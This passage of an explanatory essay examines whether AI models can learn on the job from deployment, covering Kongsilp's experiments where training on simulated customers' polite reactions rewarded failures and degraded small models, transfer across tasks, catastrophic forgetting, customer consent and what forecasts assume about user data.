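Kongsilp then had a separate model read the customers' reactions and made the customers behave more like real people, who are often polite about failure. One customer asked for loafers, got nothing and left saying "thank you so much for trying to help me!" The model reading the reactions gave this its top score, so the failed attempt became training data. Three of the five runs collapsed after learning from such attempts on the first night.

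An improved version first checked whether the customer had given a clear verdict on the result. Four of its five runs scored 53 to 60 on day 14, but only 9 to 22 by day 60. They learned from about two attempts a day, compared with about 20 for runs that used the true score. It is unclear whether learning from so few attempts caused the decline, because some earlier runs learned from even fewer and still held their gains for two weeks. Real users might make more attempts usable, since Jin and colleagues expect people to give more feedback once they know that a model will learn from it.

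A judge can't use a customer's reaction to detect a failure the customer doesn't know about. Kongsilp also used τ²-bench, a customer-service test in which success depends on changes to a database that the customer never sees. In this test, 80% of the attempts accepted as lessons were failures for which customers had thanked the model. The larger model's overall score fell from 23% to 4% in 30 days. Rewards based on consequences would help here, because a real traveler would eventually discover that a flight hadn't been canceled, but the developer would have to wait for those consequences.

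These were very small models with simulated customers, and a frontier model may judge its own work much better. Pooling would also dilute isolated mistakes. In Kongsilp's runs, a single failed attempt could make up most of the first night's training, but it would barely affect training that pooled data from millions of copies. Pooling wouldn't remove a bias that affects all the copies, such as the one introduced when customers thank an assistant that has failed.

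### Do lessons from one job help with another?

The customer-service test also covered skills the model didn't practice. The larger model trained on airline and retail tasks but never on telecom tasks. The table gives its success rates before and after 30 days.

| Tasks | Trained on true outcomes | Trained on customers' reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Airline (practiced) | 28% → 35% | 25% → 2% |
| Retail (practiced) | 11% → 6% | 11% → 3% |
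| Telecom (not practiced) | 32% → 10% | 33% → 8% |

Even when every lesson was correct, the model became much worse at telecom tasks. About three quarters of those lessons came from airline tasks, where it succeeded most often. Changes of less than about ten points could be noise, and there was no comparison run without learning. But telecom scores fell in all six runs that used true outcomes. A copy that improves at its own job may therefore get worse at others. Pooling could correct some of this, because other copies would be practicing telecom.

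Jin and colleagues found that training a model on corrected mathematics also improved its scores in other subjects, so lessons can carry over. But those lessons concerned general reasoning rather than the details of a job.

Many skills are useful in only one workplace. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel gives the example of a biologist who decides whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. Laboratories prepare slides differently, so a model trained for one may not work well in another. Patel uses this to argue that developers can't teach a model every job in advance. The example also weakens his case for pooling what copies of a model learn, because a lesson that applies to only one laboratory adds little to a model that serves everyone. Pooling would help more if the copies learned general ways to pick up such tasks quickly.

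### Can many copies' lessons fit into one model?

Training a neural network on something new can overwrite what it learned before, because the same weights store both. Researchers first saw this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that it still affects large language models. The standard remedy is replay, which mixes old examples with the new ones.

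Some evidence from industry is encouraging. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) reports on models that predict when machines at Bosch need maintenance. Over five years, 25 product configurations entered production, and the machines generated too much data to keep. Methods designed to limit forgetting made better predictions than the alternatives, including a separate model for each configuration, and reduced cost indicators by more than 40%. However, these tasks are far more alike than the jobs in an economy, and the models weren't language models.

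A laboratory can avoid some forgetting by retraining on old and new conversations together, if it is allowed to keep the old ones. Patel describes a similar suggestion by Beren Millidge, in which specialized agents learn on the job and bring their lessons back to a "hive mind" model that absorbs them in batches. This resembles today's retraining, except that the agents would return with skills already learned.

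A user's correction also has to keep helping after the conversation ends. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, found that ordinary reinforcement learning over two attempts taught models to use a critique but barely improved their first attempts. They therefore trained the model to produce the improved second answer from the original request alone.

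This works only if the reward has the right point of comparison. Suppose a critique raises the success rate from 25% to 90%, and the model makes eight revised attempts. If the training program compares the revisions with each other, it learns nothing when all eight succeed, which happens

0.9⁸ ≈ 43%

of the time. Song and colleagues instead subtract the average score of the first attempts, so each successful revision gets 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Their method beat standard training on puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing. An automated judge wrote the critiques, though, and users' comments would probably be less reliable.

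Lessons from different users can also conflict. Among 5,000 WildChat users whose preferences Jin and colleagues summarized, 49.9% wanted detailed answers and 36.0% wanted short ones. Averaging these lessons would suit neither group, so a pooled model would have to learn when each applies.

### Would customers allow it?

Contracts normally prevent laboratories from training on business customers' data, and most of the jobs in Patel's argument are in businesses. An employer may also object to a model that learns from the company's best engineers and is then used by a competitor.

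Within one company, a new copy of a model could still pick up the skills of the other AI workers almost immediately, as Patel points out. In Hagiu and Wright's terms, this is within-user learning, so it wouldn't improve the laboratory's next model for everyone else. When a model learns on a phone or laptop, the use Kongsilp had in mind, the data can stay hidden even from the developer.

A laboratory could compensate customers for permission to use their data, as OpenAI already does by giving some API customers free usage. It would probably have to offer much more for the right to learn a company's most valuable skills.

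### Progress without users

Laboratories are mainly pursuing a different approach, which Patel describes in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. They train models on millions of automatically checked tasks, hoping this will produce general problem-solving skills. Models need far more examples than people do, but a laboratory pays for this training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions.

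Supporters of this approach also think a model may not need to change its weights to learn on the job. If an employee takes six months to become productive, a model could perhaps keep six months of experience in its context, the text it can consider at once. An agent that made ten attempts a day at 200,000 tokens each would produce 250 million tokens in 125 working days. Unless contexts become enormous, the model would have to rely on a selection or summary of that text, which brings back the problem Patel had with his essays. Even if this works, a record of one customer's work doesn't by itself teach the model anything about another's.

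Patel argues that automatic checks are not enough, because a task must also be easy to practice many times in parallel. A thousand agents can each work on their own copy of a software project, but they can't all test the same checkout page on Amazon without being blocked. Developers can build imitation websites, but this takes a lot of work. Live use could therefore contribute most where the environment is hard to copy, although it would usually provide only one attempt at each task.

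Alternatively, automated researchers might discover how to make models learn on the job. Patel finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that people have failed to solve for decades. But a system doesn't have to learn like a child to write code, run experiments and compare learning algorithms. If automated research succeeds first, continual learning could result from rapid progress rather than cause it.

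Patel also takes labs' spending on training for particular tools, such as spreadsheets and browsers, as a sign that they don't expect models to learn on the job soon. This is weak evidence, because a lab that did expect it would still have reason to teach every copy of its model to use a browser before release.

### Would the first laboratory run away with it?

Predictions about when continual learning will arrive differ widely. In June 2025, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn white-collar work as easily as a person. That August, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the problem might be less difficult than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas later predicted a satisfying solution in 2026, according to Transformer. By December 2025, Patel expected labs to release an early form in 2026 but thought human-level learning would take another five to ten years.

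He therefore doesn't expect the first laboratory with continual learning to leave the others behind. Its early version would be limited, and rivals would soon learn to copy and improve it. He adds that earlier flywheels, including one based on people's use of chatbots, did little to reduce competition.

This argument applies more to the learning algorithm than to what agents learn with it. A rival that copied the algorithm would still lack what the leader's agents had learned at work, though it could recover some of that through distillation. The leader's advantage would then depend on how much of what its agents had learned was useful elsewhere.

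### Where deployment appears in forecasts

Patel complains that the usual scenarios for very fast progress leave out learning from deployment. In these scenarios, AI writes the software for its successors, and in some it also improves the chips they run on. The forecasting model cited in *Model access for third-parties* likewise measures progress by how much AI speeds up software research, and a laboratory can increase that speedup through internal deployment alone.

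Forecasts more often treat deployment as a source of revenue that pays for compute than as a source of data. A forecast that only extends a trend in benchmark scores may not mention deployment, but the trend already includes whatever user data contributed in the past. Adding a separate bonus for user data would count that contribution twice, unless the forecaster expects it to grow.

An example with invented numbers shows how much it would have to grow. Suppose efficiency improves fourfold in a year, made up of a factor of 1.2 from user data and 3.33 from everything else. If on-the-job learning tripled the contribution of user data, the yearly improvement would be

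1.2³ × 3.33 ≈ 5.8

Since improvements multiply, the pace rises by a factor of log(5.8) / log(4), or about 1.26. To double the pace to sixteenfold a year, user data would have to contribute a factor of 4.8, almost nine times its previous contribution on a log scale. A small data channel can therefore become several times stronger without causing an explosion.

A laboratory could measure the value of pooling lessons across customers. It could train one version of a model on lessons from many consenting customers and another on artificial tasks, using the same amount of compute, then test both with customers whose data neither had used. If the first version did clearly better at unfamiliar jobs, and its lead grew as the laboratory deployed more copies, forecasters would have reason to include deployment as a source of data. If it improved only for existing customers, that would suggest personalization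 instead.

Outsiders would have to look for indirect signs. One would be laboratories offering business customers large discounts for the right to learn from their work. Another would be if, between major releases, models improved fastest at jobs that many customers use them for but that are hard to simulate. If models that laboratories use only internally improved just as fast at those jobs, wide deployment would probably be adding little as a source of data.
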